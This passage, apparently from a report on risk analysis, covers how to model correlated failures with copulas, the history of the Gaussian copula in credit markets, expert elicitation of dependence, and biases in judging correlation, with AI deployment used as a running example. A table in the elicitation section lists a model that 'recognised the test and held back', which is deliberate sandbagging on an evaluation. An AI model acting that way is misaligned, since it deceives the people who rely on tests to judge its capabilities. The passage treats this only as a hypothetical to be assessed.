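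| Event | One-factor Gaussian | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 copies fail | 1 in 925 | 1 in 925 |
| All of 10 copies fail | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of 1,000 copies fail | 1 in 90 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than 500 of 1,000 fail | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than 100 of 1,000 fail | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |

The Gaussian co-failure rate falls as copies are added because each copy has some chance of not failing, however bad the shared conditions (Z) are. With more copies, it becomes more likely that at least one does not fail. For ten copies to fail together, Z typically has to be about 4 standard deviations above its mean. For 1,000 copies it has to be about 6.5, which almost never happens. A common shock makes every copy fail, so the probability that it causes them all to fail together is the same for any number of copies.

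Both models are special cases of Eckhardt and Lee's formula with different distributions of θ. As the number of copies m grows, θ^m shrinks to zero unless θ is 1, so the co-failure rate approaches the probability of conditions under which every copy is certain to fail. That probability is π in the shock model and zero in the Gaussian one. Chen proves the same contrast and shows that the ratio of the shock model's co-failure rate to the Gaussian model's grows without limit as m increases.

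A finite group of copies can all fail together even if an attack is only nearly certain to defeat each one. An attack that independently defeats each copy with probability 0.999 will defeat all of 1,000 copies 37 per cent of the time, but at a probability of 0.9 it will almost never do so. Tests of a new attack on a deployed model should therefore distinguish between similar high success rates.

The last two rows of the table complicate the case against the Gaussian model. If a disaster requires only half the copies to fail, the two models' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of less than four. If a tenth is enough, the Gaussian estimate is twenty times higher, because the Gaussian model spreads the same pairwise correlation over many moderate clusters of failures instead of a few total ones. An assessor cannot know which model is more cautious without first deciding how many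 failures make a disaster.

A positive tail dependence coefficient for each pair does not put a floor under the co-failure rate either. A Clayton copula matched to the same two-copy figures, and rotated so that its dependence lies in the failure tail, has a coefficient of 0.04. It still puts the co-failure rate of ten copies at about 2 in a million, even lower than the Gaussian figure. In Chen's simulations, the one-factor prediction was too low by a small, bounded factor under a Clayton copula, and by a factor of more than ten million under a rare common shock.

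### A proof with three components

A small example shows that the gap between the shock and Gaussian models comes from a general problem, not from their particular formulas. The table gives two possible joint distributions for three components, adapted from Chen's proof.

| Components that fail | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/4 |
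| Only C | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only A and B | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A and C | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only B and C | 1/4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

In both distributions, each component fails half the time and each pair fails together in a quarter of cases. Since a quarter is one half times one half, every pair is independent and has zero correlation. Yet the probability that all three fail together is 0 in the first distribution and 1/4 in the second, compared with 1/8 under full independence. No formula that uses only marginal probabilities and pairwise correlations can give the right answer for both.

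The same thing can happen with rare failures. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases and every pair is independent, all three could fail together in anywhere from zero to 100 cases in a million. If all three were mutually independent, they would fail together once in a million cases. An auditor who found no correlation in any pair and assumed full independence could therefore underestimate the rate of triple failure by up to a factor of 100.

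Larger groups leave more room for such differences. A joint distribution for ten components has 1,023 free probabilities, and the marginal and pairwise probabilities fix only 55 of them. A modeller who derives a co-failure rate for ten components from pairs has filled in the rest by assumption. Where records allow, it is better to count how often the whole group fails. Chen recommends this for groups of language models and puts a confidence interval around the count. The interval will be wide if such cases are few.

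### Correlated errors and correlated severities

The one-factor example has two correlations, 0.10 between the errors and 0.45 between the hidden severities. Statisticians call the second the tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900. It is the correlation that two normally distributed severities would need to reproduce an observed table of passes and failures. An analyst finds it by adjusting ρ until the bivariate normal distribution gives the observed rate of joint failure.

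Using the error correlation in place of the hidden correlation makes joint failures look much too rare. In the one-factor model, using ρ = 0.10 instead of 0.45 lowers the probability that two copies fail together from 11 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, and the probability that ten do from 4 in a million to less than one in a trillion. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, so 67 language models appeared to fail together on a mathematics test 32 times as often as the one-factor model predicted. The correct calibration reduced the factor to about 2.5. The paper's formal comparison of the shock and Gaussian models also describes the correlation as one between errors, although its proof uses the hidden correlation.

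Error correlations also change with the failure rate, even if the hidden correlation stays the same. For the earlier pair of safeguards with a hidden correlation of 0.5, the error correlation drops from 0.12 to 0.05 if each fails once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 100. A developer who improved both safeguards might conclude that they had become more independent, even though their severities were as closely linked as before.

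The tetrachoric correlation has the same weakness as any copula fitted to pass-or-fail records. It makes the one-factor model match how often pairs of copies fail together, but this does not show whether the model is accurate for larger groups.

### The formula in the credit market

Banks relied on the one-factor Gaussian model for years to price pools of loans. In that setting, a borrower's default corresponds to a failure, and the hidden variable represents the state of the economy. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed describing each borrower by the time until default, estimating the marginal distributions from market prices, and joining them with a copula. Li got the idea from actuaries studying how the death of one spouse affects the other, according to an interview in Puccetti and Scherer (2018), *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*.

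Li's paper states that the marginal distributions do not determine a unique joint distribution, and it lists several copulas. It also shows that CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk, was already using a Gaussian copula, though not under that name. Li also distinguishes hidden from observed correlation. In one example, a correlation of 0.1 between two firms' asset values gives a correlation between their defaults of only 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year.

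Traders settled on the version with a single correlation for all pairs. The defaults are independent once the hidden variable is fixed, so a computer can quickly calculate the distribution of total losses. Li told Puccetti and Scherer that the market also needed a simple model for communication, and that having one parameter made it easy to quote prices.

The main use was for collateralised debt obligations, which divide the losses on a pool of loans or bonds into slices. Investors in the equity slice bear the first losses, those in the mezzanine slices bear the next, and those in the senior slices lose money only if many borrowers default. Changing the correlation moves risk between the slices without changing the expected loss on the pool. Li gives the related example of a contract that pays $1 at the first default among five borrowers if it happens within two years. The contract is worth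 $0.58 if the defaults are independent and $0.16 if they are perfectly correlated, because independent defaults give five separate chances to trigger the payment.

If the one-factor Gaussian model were right, the same correlation would explain the prices of all the slices. Traders could check this by calculating the correlation implied by each slice's price. These implied correlations differed from slice to slice in a pattern practitioners called a smile, and matching the prices of the senior slices required more dependence than the model supplied. The shock example above produces a similar pattern. An analyst who fitted the Gaussian model to it would infer a correlation of 0.13 from how often more than a tenth of the copies fail, 0.45 from the pairs, and 0.57 from how often more than half fail. Such differences suggest that the model assumes the wrong form of dependence. The evidence from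 the credit market was less clear, because prices there also include the compensation investors demand for bearing risk.

Banks responded by using a different correlation for each level of loss, which reproduced the prices without explaining them. Analysts at Lehman Brothers argued for the t copula because of its tail dependence, but Li recalls that users found it made little difference to the value of the slices. He also cites later work in which it fitted the smile less well than the Gaussian copula did. In 2005, fears of defaults among American car makers pushed prices to levels that the model had difficulty matching. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) discusses this "correlation crisis" alongside the crash of 2007–08.

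Their title comes from the best-known argument that the model was to blame for the financial crisis, Salmon's (2009) Wired article *The Formula that Killed Wall Street*. Salmon argued that people largely ignored warnings about the limits of Li's formula because it was so deeply entrenched and was making them so much money. Li rejects the charge. The crisis began with subprime mortgages, which Li considers unsuitable for the model because borrowers can repay early as well as default, and because one mortgage bond may contain thousands of loans. But Li accepts that the model may have helped the corporate credit derivatives market grow large.

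Li has an obvious interest in this verdict, and some of the interview counts against it. The three main rating agencies adopted the Gaussian copula around 2004 or 2005, and Li says that for one class of investment vehicle they used a period-by-period copula model that substantially underestimated the correlation risk. Drawing on 114 interviews with market participants, MacKenzie and Spears look beyond the mathematics to how investment banks used the models for communication, risk control and especially setting bonuses. A bank that uses a model to calculate bonuses has reasons to keep it that are unrelated to its accuracy.

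Li also doubts that a different copula would have prevented the crisis. Before the crash, Li's team found that new subprime mortgages were defaulting at three to seven times the rate of earlier ones, while the market still priced bonds backed by such loans near full value. Those prices reflected errors in the marginal default probabilities, which no choice of copula would have corrected.

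## How experts are asked about dependence

Nobody can fit a copula to joint AI catastrophes, because none has been recorded, and data on everyday failures are a poor substitute. Unlike credit traders, assessors also have no market prices to compare their copulas with, so they have to rely on judgement. The ranges that Murray and colleagues collect from experts determine the marginal distributions but not how the inputs vary together. Dependence elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements about how they do.

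Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, treat dependence as a property of an expert's beliefs. Two quantities are dependent for an expert who would revise their view of one on learning the other. For example, a developer's test and a criminal group may have no contact, but an expert who is unsure how capable a model is will expect greater losses from misuse after learning that the test understated the model's abilities. Two experts who know different things can therefore disagree about dependence without either being mistaken.

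### Five questions about one pair

In the earlier example, the test's shortfall is spread evenly from 0 to 40 points, and a year's losses from misuse follow an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million. The shortfall has a median of 20 points and a 95th percentile of 38. The losses have a median of $6.9 million and a 95th percentile of $30 million. An analyst could ask experts about the link between the two in five main ways.

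The most direct question is "What is the rank correlation between shortfall and losses?" It usually refers to Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities' percentiles. If r is the answer, the parameter of a Gaussian copula is

ρ = 2 sin(πr/6)

so an answer of 0.48 gives a ρ of 0.5. The question is short, but the expert has to know what a correlation of 0.48 looks like.

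Experts need less statistics to answer a question about conditional probability, such as "Suppose the shortfall turns out to be above 20 points. How likely are losses above $6.9 million?" Someone who thinks the two are independent will answer one half. An answer of P converts to a correlation of ρ = sin(π(P − 1/2)), so an answer of two thirds again gives 0.5.

To elicit a conditional exceedance probability, the analyst asks the same question with higher thresholds: "Given a shortfall above 38 points, how likely are losses above $30 million?" If the two were independent, the answer would now be 5 per cent. No simple formula converts the expert's answer to ρ, so the analyst tries values of ρ until the copula reproduces that answer. An answer of 24 per cent gives a ρ of 0.5.

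To elicit a probability of concordance, an analyst asks the expert to compare two cases: "Of two comparable models, the test understated the first by more. How likely is it that misuse of the first also costs more?" Kendall's tau is twice the answer minus 1, so an answer of two thirds gives a tau of one third. That corresponds to a Gaussian ρ of sin(π × tau/2), or 0.5, a Gumbel θ of 1.5, or a Clayton θ of 1. As Werner and colleagues note, the question only makes sense if there is a population to draw from. It therefore suits routine model releases better than a unique event.

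Finally, the expert can choose a phrase that describes the relationship. One scale has seven points, from a very strong negative relationship (1) to a very strong positive one (7). The analyst subtracts 4 from the score and divides by 3 to get a rank correlation. A score of 5 becomes 0.33 and a score of 6 becomes 0.67, and the expert can't choose a value between them. Experts find such scales easy to use, but the analyst decides which correlation each phrase stands for.

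If the failures are yes-or-no events, a conditional probability can go straight into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its direct causes. Suppose again that a test misses a dangerous capability with probability 0.3 and that serious misuse has a probability of 0.02. An expert puts the probability of misuse at 0.05 if the test missed the capability. The table also needs the probability of misuse if the test did not miss it, but the expert cannot choose this number freely, because only a value of about 0.007 is consistent with the overall probability of 0.02.

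### Answers that cannot all be true

A set of answers is coherent if some joint distribution satisfies all of them. In the last example, the upper Fréchet bound limits the probability of misuse after a missed capability to 0.02/0.3, or 6.7 per cent. Verbal scales can break this limit without anyone noticing. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann introduced in 1983 for analysing mistakes by human operators, converts words into conditional probabilities with the formula

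P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

where K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If A is the missed capability and B is the misuse, even "low" dependence gives 6.9 per cent, which is impossible. The formula is safe only when A is no more likely than B. With A and B swapped, "low" gives a valid joint probability of 0.0067, barely above the 0.006 for independence.

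Correlations between three or more quantities can also contradict one another. Suppose an expert estimates that the model's true capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the shortfall and 0.8 with losses, and that shortfall and losses have a correlation of 0.1. Each number is reasonable alone. But if all three quantities are measured in standard deviations, the variance of shortfall plus losses minus 1.6 times capability is −0.36, and a variance cannot be negative. A correlation matrix that gives every such combination a positive variance is called positive definite. For the matrix to be positive definite with two correlations of 0.8, the third must lie between 0.28 and 1.

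The analyst can replace an impossible matrix with a nearby valid one, but the model then contains numbers that the expert never gave and may reject. The analyst can instead tell the expert the permitted range before each question, but Werner and colleagues warn that this can make the questions much less intuitive.

### Which answers inform the tail

The first two questions, the concordance question and the verbal scale all concern the whole distribution or its middle. The table shows the conditional probability that losses exceed a given percentile if the shortfall exceeds the same percentile, under independence and under four copulas that all have a Kendall's tau of one third.

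| Copula | Above the median | Above the 95th percentile | Above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 67% | 10% | 2% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 67% | 24% | 13% |
| t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 67% | 34% | 29% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 42% |

The four copulas give probabilities at the 99th percentile that differ by a factor of about 20, but an expert's answer of "two thirds" to the question about medians does not help the analyst choose between them. An answer about the 95th percentile is useful only if the expert can tell 24 per cent from 34 per cent.

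Werner (2018), in *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, uses this contrast to choose a copula. The expert answers one question about the medians and one about a percentile in the tail, and the analyst plots both answers against the curves of several families. Both are needed because almost any family can match a single answer. A Gumbel copula fitted only to an answer of 24 per cent at the 95th percentile would imply about 58 per cent at the median, so if the expert also answered 67 per cent at the median, a Gaussian copula would fit better. No finite number of such answers can determine the tail dependence coefficient, because it is a limit.

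Another method builds the tail probability out of causes. Arbenz and Canestraro proposed it in 2012 for insurance, and Werner and colleagues report that the actuaries who used it found it easy. The expert lists the events that could make X extreme, then judges how likely each is to be responsible and how likely it is to make Y extreme too. Multiplying the two probabilities for each event and adding up the products approximates the conditional exceedance probability. For instance:

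| Reason for an extreme shortfall | Probability of this reason | Probability of extreme losses in that case |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognised the test and held back | 50% | 40% |
| Users found better ways to use it after release | 30% | 20% |
| Something else | 20% | 5% |

The products add up to 27 per cent. This estimate assumes that the reasons do not overlap and that, once the reason is known, the shortfall carries no further information about losses. Both assumptions are disputable, but colleagues can discuss them more easily than a bare figure.

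### Dividing the distribution step by step

Werner, Bedford and Quigley (2018), in *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*, avoid choosing a copula family at all. Their method divides the square of possible percentile pairs into rectangles, and each answer determines how much probability one region contains. For shortfall and losses, the questions could run as follows:

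1. Given a shortfall above 20 points, how likely are losses above $6.9 million? (Answer: 0.67.)
2. Given a shortfall above 38 points, how likely are losses above $6.9 million? (Answer: 0.85.)
3. Given losses above $30 million, how likely is a shortfall above 20 points? (Answer: 0.85.)
4. Given a shortfall above 38 points, how likely are losses above $30 million? (Answer: 0.34.)

The expert never has to imagine more than one condition at a time. Before each question, the analyst calculates which answers are still possible. The fourth answer cannot exceed 0.85, because losses above $30 million are also above $6.9 million. If the expert then considers losses above $46 million, their 99th percentile, the limit falls to 0.20, because the probability of such losses is 1 per cent and the probability of the condition is 5 per cent. In more complicated cases, the analyst uses linear programming to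 find the smallest and largest probability that a region can contain given the earlier answers. The linear program never has more than 12 unknowns and nine constraints, however many questions have come before.

Infinitely many copulas still match any finite set of answers. A minimum-information method chooses the one closest to independence, as measured by relative information. For a copula with density c, this is the integral of c × log c over the unit square, which is zero for independence and positive for any other copula. In sequential refined partitioning, the chosen copula spreads the probability evenly within each rectangle, so the analyst can stop after any question and still have a complete distribution. Other versions start from a rank correlation, or from an expected value that relates to something observable, such as the failure times of two machine parts.

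This is a strong assumption for anyone interested in the extremes, although Werner, Bedford and Quigley call it weak. After the four answers above, the density is constant beyond both 95th percentiles, so the conditional exceedance probability falls in proportion to the share of cases that remain. It is 34 per cent at the 95th percentile, 7 per cent at the 99th and 0.7 per cent at the 99.9th. An expert with a t copula in mind would have said 34, 29 and 26 per cent. The minimum-information copula is therefore always asymptotically independent beyond the last threshold in the questions, so an assessor who cares about rarer events has to ask about them.

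The paper's example concerns insurance against terrorism. Sixteen experts assessed how many attacks Central Asia and Western Europe would each see in 2017, and one professional who accepted their combined result, possibly one of the sixteen, assessed the dependence. The printed answers contain an error that the method should prevent: given an extreme year in Central Asia, more than 225 attacks in Western Europe is given a higher probability (0.04) than more than 197 (0.025), which is impossible. Another answer is 0.03 where independence would give 0.5, which hardly fits the paper's description of the dependence as slightly negative. These may be misprints, but they show how hard it is to check conditional probabilities by eye.

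### Networks, and the growing number of questions

Non-parametric Bayesian networks use rank correlations instead of probability tables, so they can handle continuous quantities. The expert draws arrows from causes to effects and gives a correlation for each arrow. The correlation between shortfall and losses is the one that remains once capability is known, as in the vine copula for these three quantities.

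Using a conditional correlation removes the earlier problem with the three correlations. If shortfall and losses each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and all three quantities are jointly normal, the overall correlation between shortfall and losses is 0.64 + 0.36r, where r is their correlation conditional on capability. Any r from −1 to 1 gives a valid correlation matrix.

Obtaining r is harder. The analyst can add conditions to the question: "Suppose that capability and shortfall are both above their medians. How likely are losses to be above their median?" If the expert has already answered 0.7 for above-median capability alone, and shortfall is above its median in three quarters of those cases, the new answer must lie between 0.60 and 0.93. Each further cause adds a condition and changes the range. The analyst can instead ask for the ratio of one cause's correlation to another's,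 but proponents of this format found that experts often thought in terms of the correlations themselves. If the analyst converts the answers with Gaussian copulas, the network has no tail dependence, whatever the experts believe about extremes.

Networks of yes-or-no events have a different problem, which is that an effect with k possible causes needs a probability for each of the 2^k combinations of those causes. A noisy-OR model reduces this to one question per cause: "How likely is the effect if this cause is present and all others are absent?" It assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. A leaky version adds one probability for causes outside the model. The next table shows how many answers are needed, apart from the marginal distributions.

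| What the expert provides | 3 quantities | 10 quantities | 20 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correlation per pair | 3 | 45 | 190 |
| Four partitioning answers per pair | 12 | 180 | 760 |
| Full table for one effect, with the rest as its causes | 4 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Leaky noisy-OR for the same effect | 3 | 10 | 20 |

A noisy-OR model reduces the number of questions, but it assumes that two causes that are each harmless alone are also harmless together. A missed capability may do damage only if someone misuses it, and misuse may succeed only if the test missed the capability. The model would then exclude the coincidence that the assessor is looking for. For a non-parametric network, the expert gives one correlation per arrow, so at most one per pair of variables. Each arrow that the expert leaves out saves a question but adds an assumption of independence or conditional independence.

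### From choosing experts to combining their answers

The questions are one step in a longer procedure, which Werner describes from preparation to feedback. The analyst first chooses subject experts, who need not be statisticians. In the running example, these would be people who build evaluations and people who study cybercrime, since few will know both fields well.

Before experts are asked about dependence, the group needs to agree on one set of marginal distributions, from data or from an earlier round of elicitation. If one expert puts the 95th percentile of losses at $30 million and another at $300 million, "losses above the 95th percentile" means a different event to each of them, and averaging their answers would make no sense.

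Training teaches experts the question format and warns them about common mistakes, such as confusing the probability of A given B with that of B given A. Werner notes that textbooks often explain independence by saying that one variable "has no effect on" another, which suggests that dependence must be causal. Experts can practise on questions with known answers, and simulations can show them what a given correlation looks like.

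The experts then discuss causes before they give any numbers. In Werner's scenario mapping, an expert starts from the extreme outcome and works back to events that could cause it, some of them already visible, then considers how the same events would affect the second quantity. In the terrorism study, the expert worked back from more than 199 attacks in Central Asia to the activities of local separatists, and found little reason to expect those activities to increase attacks in Western Europe, where different groups were active. For AI, an expert would start from a shortfall above 38 points, ask what could have caused it, and then ask whether the same cause would also help criminals.

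After the experts answer, the analyst fits a model and shows them what it implies, for example with a scatter plot or with probabilities at percentiles that the questions did not cover. If an expert's answers led to a t copula, the analyst might ask whether a probability of 29 per cent at the 99th percentile seems right. An expert who finds that figure absurd can revise their answers.

Experts can reach a joint view by discussion, though one of them may dominate, or the analyst can combine their separate answers mathematically. The combined result depends on which numbers the analyst averages. Suppose one expert thinks that two safeguards, each with a failure probability of 1 per cent, are independent, and another thinks they always fail together. Averaging the correlations between severities, 0 and 1, gives a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.5 and 1,290 joint failures per million cases. Averaging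 the joint probabilities gives 5,050 per million. The second figure is the better summary if the analyst believes one expert is right but does not know which, because it gives weight to the possibility of complete dependence.

Averaging can also create dependence that no expert reported. If one expert thinks that two safeguards each fail with probability 0.001 and another thinks 0.1, and both consider the failures independent, the averaged joint probability is about twice the product of the averaged marginals. This added dependence is reasonable if the expert who is right about one safeguard is probably right about the other, but it contradicts a network built on the assumption that the failures are independent. Experts can avoid the problem by agreeing on the marginals first.

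The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. The alternative is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows. Werner reports a study in which eight experts judged how often rain in Rotterdam that lasted more than four hours also exceeded 6 millimetres. Both thresholds were 95th percentiles. The experts' answers implied a rank correlation of 0.26 with equal weights and 0.58 with performance weights, compared with a measured value of 0.62.

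That result is less encouraging than it appears because the weighted combination has the same accuracy score as the best single expert, so the weighting seems to have selected one person. A different expert scored best when the question concerned the median, which suggests that testing experts on ordinary conditions may identify the wrong people to judge extremes. For AI catastrophes, there are no recorded answers about extremes to test experts on.

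### What analysts do in practice

Werner and colleagues searched for published risk and decision analyses in which experts had assessed dependence, and found 53. Bayesian networks were the most common model, at 61 per cent, and experts mostly gave single conditional probabilities or used verbal scales for them. Copulas were much rarer, and most of the experience with them came from banking and insurance. Environmental and ecological questions accounted for 39 per cent of the cases and infrastructure for 24 per cent. The percentages apparently count some studies more than once.

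The reporting was often poor. In 37 per cent of cases the publication did not explain how the analysts combined the experts' answers, while 22 per cent used performance weights and 19 per cent equal weights. Guides to eliciting single quantities recommend five to ten experts, but only 15 per cent of cases were in that range, 22 per cent used fewer than five, and a third mentioned only "multiple" experts. Many studies used students instead of experts. Real experts often supplied only the parameters of a distribution family that the analyst had already chosen, and the publication did not justify the choice. In such a study, the experts may have determined how strong the dependence is in ordinary conditions while the analyst, perhaps without noticing, determined how often the extremes coincide.

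## How well people judge dependence

Fitting a copula to experts' answers only makes sense if the experts can judge correlations reliably, which Clemen and Reilly (1999) grant "may appear to be a tall order". Psychologists and risk analysts have tested this ability since the 1960s, mostly on students and mostly with questions about ordinary correlations rather than extremes.

### Ordinary correlations

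Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal Covariation Assessment*, compared judgements based on data with judgements based on prior beliefs. They showed students sets of pairs, such as pairs of numbers or drawings of men holding walking sticks, and asked them to rate the strength of each relationship on a scale up to 100. The students barely noticed correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, and their average rating reached the middle of the scale only when the true correlation was about 0.85. The students also rated relationships about which they had beliefs but no data, such as that between two measures of children's honesty. They rated these much higher, often far above the measured correlations.

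The rating scale may partly explain the first result, since an untrained person has no reason to equate a rating of 50 with a correlation of 0.5. The conditions behind the second result are closer to those of an AI risk assessor, who has theories about joint catastrophes but no records of them. The second result suggests that such an assessor will overestimate the dependence, but the few tests of domain experts do not consistently support this.

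How the question is asked also matters. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking for the same correlation in two experiments, and found that asking for it directly was the most accurate. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or two share prices. Conditional probabilities came fourth in accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities came last and often implied impossible correlations. This is awkward for risk analysts, who mostly ask for conditional probabilities and need joint ones. But the students knew the subject matter from everyday life or their studies. They might have found it harder to estimate a correlation between two things they had never seen vary.

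Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, set a harder task. Their 14 participants were nine graduate students with formal training in statistics and five researchers. They judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations relate to one another and to fine-particle pollution at a site in Alabama. A week before the workshop, they received two simulated data sets. One followed the real correlations. In the other, the organisers had changed the strengths of the correlations and made one of them negative.

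Each participant answered questions about conditional probabilities for one data set and about correlations and their ratios for the other. The average error was 0.23 for the correlation questions on the realistic data, and between 0.43 and 0.49 for the other three combinations of question type and data set. An error of that size is roughly the difference between no correlation and a moderate one. Asking about correlations therefore gave better results only where the answers made physical sense.

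### Scoring a set of answers

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also scored each participant's correlations as a set. If T is the matrix of true correlations and E is the expert's matrix, the dependence calibration score is

score = 1 − √(1 − (det T × det E)^(1/4) / (det((T + E)/2))^(1/2))

Here det is the determinant of the matrix, which is 1 if all the correlations are zero and falls towards 0 as the quantities come closer to determining one another. A perfect match scores 1, but large errors can also score fairly high. For a single pair with a true correlation of 0.5, an expert who answers zero scores 0.80, and one who answers 0.9 scores 0.63. The score also does not show whether the expert judged the dependence too strong or too weak.

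Someone who assumed independence and answered zero to every question would score about 0.59 on the realistic data and 0.32 on the altered data. Seven of the 14 participants scored lower than this on the realistic data, and only three scored clearly higher on the altered data. The formula heavily penalises overestimates of strong correlations, so a low score does not mean that a participant overlooked the dependence. Still, assuming independence would have scored about as well as the typical participant did after a week with the data and half a day of discussion.

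Altering the correlations made the test unfair to experts in one respect, because their knowledge of power stations could only mislead them. The test may still suit AI risk assessment, where assessors' sense of what usually goes together comes from older systems.

### Whether good forecasters are good at dependence

Analysts who weight experts by performance usually test them on single quantities. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity, and their calibration score is high if the true values fall between these percentiles about as often as the percentages imply. If the experts who scored well were also good at judging dependence, one set of test questions would be enough.

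In the Alabama exercise, one participant had a calibration score of 0.71, while nobody else exceeded 0.04. The usual method would have given this person all the weight in their group of seven, yet the correlations they gave scored only about 0.1 on both data sets. They also gave the least informative ranges in the group, and a wide range can contain the right answer even when the best estimate is far off. The rank correlation between calibration and dependence score on the realistic data was 0.18 in one group and −0.32 in the other, and with seven people in a group, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

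The Rotterdam rainfall study mentioned earlier also gave mixed results. The best-calibrated expert was among the worst at judging dependence, but the second best did well at both. Morales Nápoles concludes in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence* that the two kinds of performance do not correlate perfectly. The study had too few experts to show that good forecasters are bad at judging dependence, but it does show that an analyst has to test this skill with separate questions rather than assume that good forecasters have it.

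### Experts asked about extremes

Of these tests, only the rainfall study compared domain experts' judgements of a joint extreme with measurements. In *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement for Risk Assessment*, Morales-Nápoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017) asked eight specialists, ranging from a PhD student to full professors, how often a shower in the longest 5 per cent also has a rainfall in the top 5 per cent. The experts' combined answer, weighted by their calibration, was 30 per cent, while the measured share across Dutch weather stations is between 55 and 64 per cent.

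If duration and amount were unrelated, the share would be 5 per cent. The experts clearly knew that the two were linked, but their answer implies that 1.5 per cent of showers are extreme in both, when the true figure is about 3 per cent.

The eight experts also judged how often a shower shorter than the median has rainfall in the top 5 per cent. This happens about 0.2 per cent of the time. Their average answer was 1.5 per cent, and all eight guessed too high. If duration and amount were independent, the figure would again be 5 per cent, so the experts erred towards independence on both questions. The lowest dependence calibration score among them was about the same as that of someone who assumed duration and amount were unrelated.

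Whether such an error is dangerous depends on which combination causes the harm. In the study's example, a road tunnel with pumps and storage cellars floods when very heavy rain falls in a short time. The simulated showers that flooded it averaged 29 millimetres in 18 minutes. Experts who overestimate heavy rain in short showers would tend to overstate the risk to the tunnel, even though they understate how often long showers bring extreme amounts. Someone assessing AI risk has the same problem if a mild evaluation failure followed by extreme misuse is more dangerous than two extremes together.

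There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The analysts had to define a shower from hourly records, using a definition the experts did not commonly use, and the experts were new to copulas. None of the eight experts had a calibration score above 0.001, and analysts normally look for at least 0.05. All but one gave the same answers for both weather stations, so the second station added little information. The questions also stopped at the 95th percentile, and catastrophes lie far beyond it. Morales Nápoles lists as an open question whether experts can recognise asymmetric dependence at all, such as when two quantities are more closely linked in one tail than in the other.

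### Errors that make joint failures look too likely

When people judge the probability that several events all happen, or that at least one does, they tend to stay too close to the probability of each single event. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered participants a choice of bets. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, a probability of 0.48, to betting on a single red draw from a bag that was half red. Yet they preferred the single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, a probability of 0.52. An assessor who reasons this way will overestimate the chance that an attack completes all its steps or that every safeguard fails, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many components fails.

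In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which cannot be true whatever the dependence between them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman found this error among experts as well as students. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group gave a 0.14 per cent probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a 0.47 per cent probability that Russia would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. Doctors made the same error 91 per cent of the time when judging combinations of symptoms.

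A vivid scenario can therefore raise the estimate of a joint failure. But the two groups' answers do not show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters may have judged the invasion scenario sensibly and underestimated the probability of a suspension because no particular reason for it came to mind. In that case, the fallacy is a reason to be cautious about estimates of marginal probabilities.

When asked for the probability of "A and B", some people also give the probability of B given A. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, note that "and" can suggest an order in time. Confusing the two probabilities makes the estimate too high by a factor of one divided by the probability of A. If A is a safeguard failure with a probability of 1 per cent, the estimate is 100 times too high.

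When people predict one quantity from another, they often choose a value about as extreme as the one they were given. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.5, a man whose weight is one standard deviation above average should be about half a standard deviation above average in height, but people guess closer to one. In the earlier example of an evaluation shortfall and misuse losses, if the shortfall is at its 95th percentile, the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 gives a median loss at about the 79th percentile, so an expert who answers "around the 90th" implies a much stronger link.

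People also tend to count the cases where both things happened and neglect the rest. Smedslund found this in 1963, when medical staff judged the link between a symptom and a disease from a series of cases. The habit is partly reasonable for rare failures, because a joint failure is more informative than another day without one. But an assessor also needs to know how many missed capabilities did not lead to harm, and a register of AI incidents may contain only those that did.

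### Errors that make joint failures look too rare

Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from four computer-generated signals. Some participants saw the signals themselves. Others saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. If the first signal is 1,600 and the other three are 800, the best estimate is the average of all four, 1,000, which a participant can work out from the reports with simple arithmetic. Somebody who averages the first signal and the three reports gets 1,300, because the first signal is included in all four numbers.

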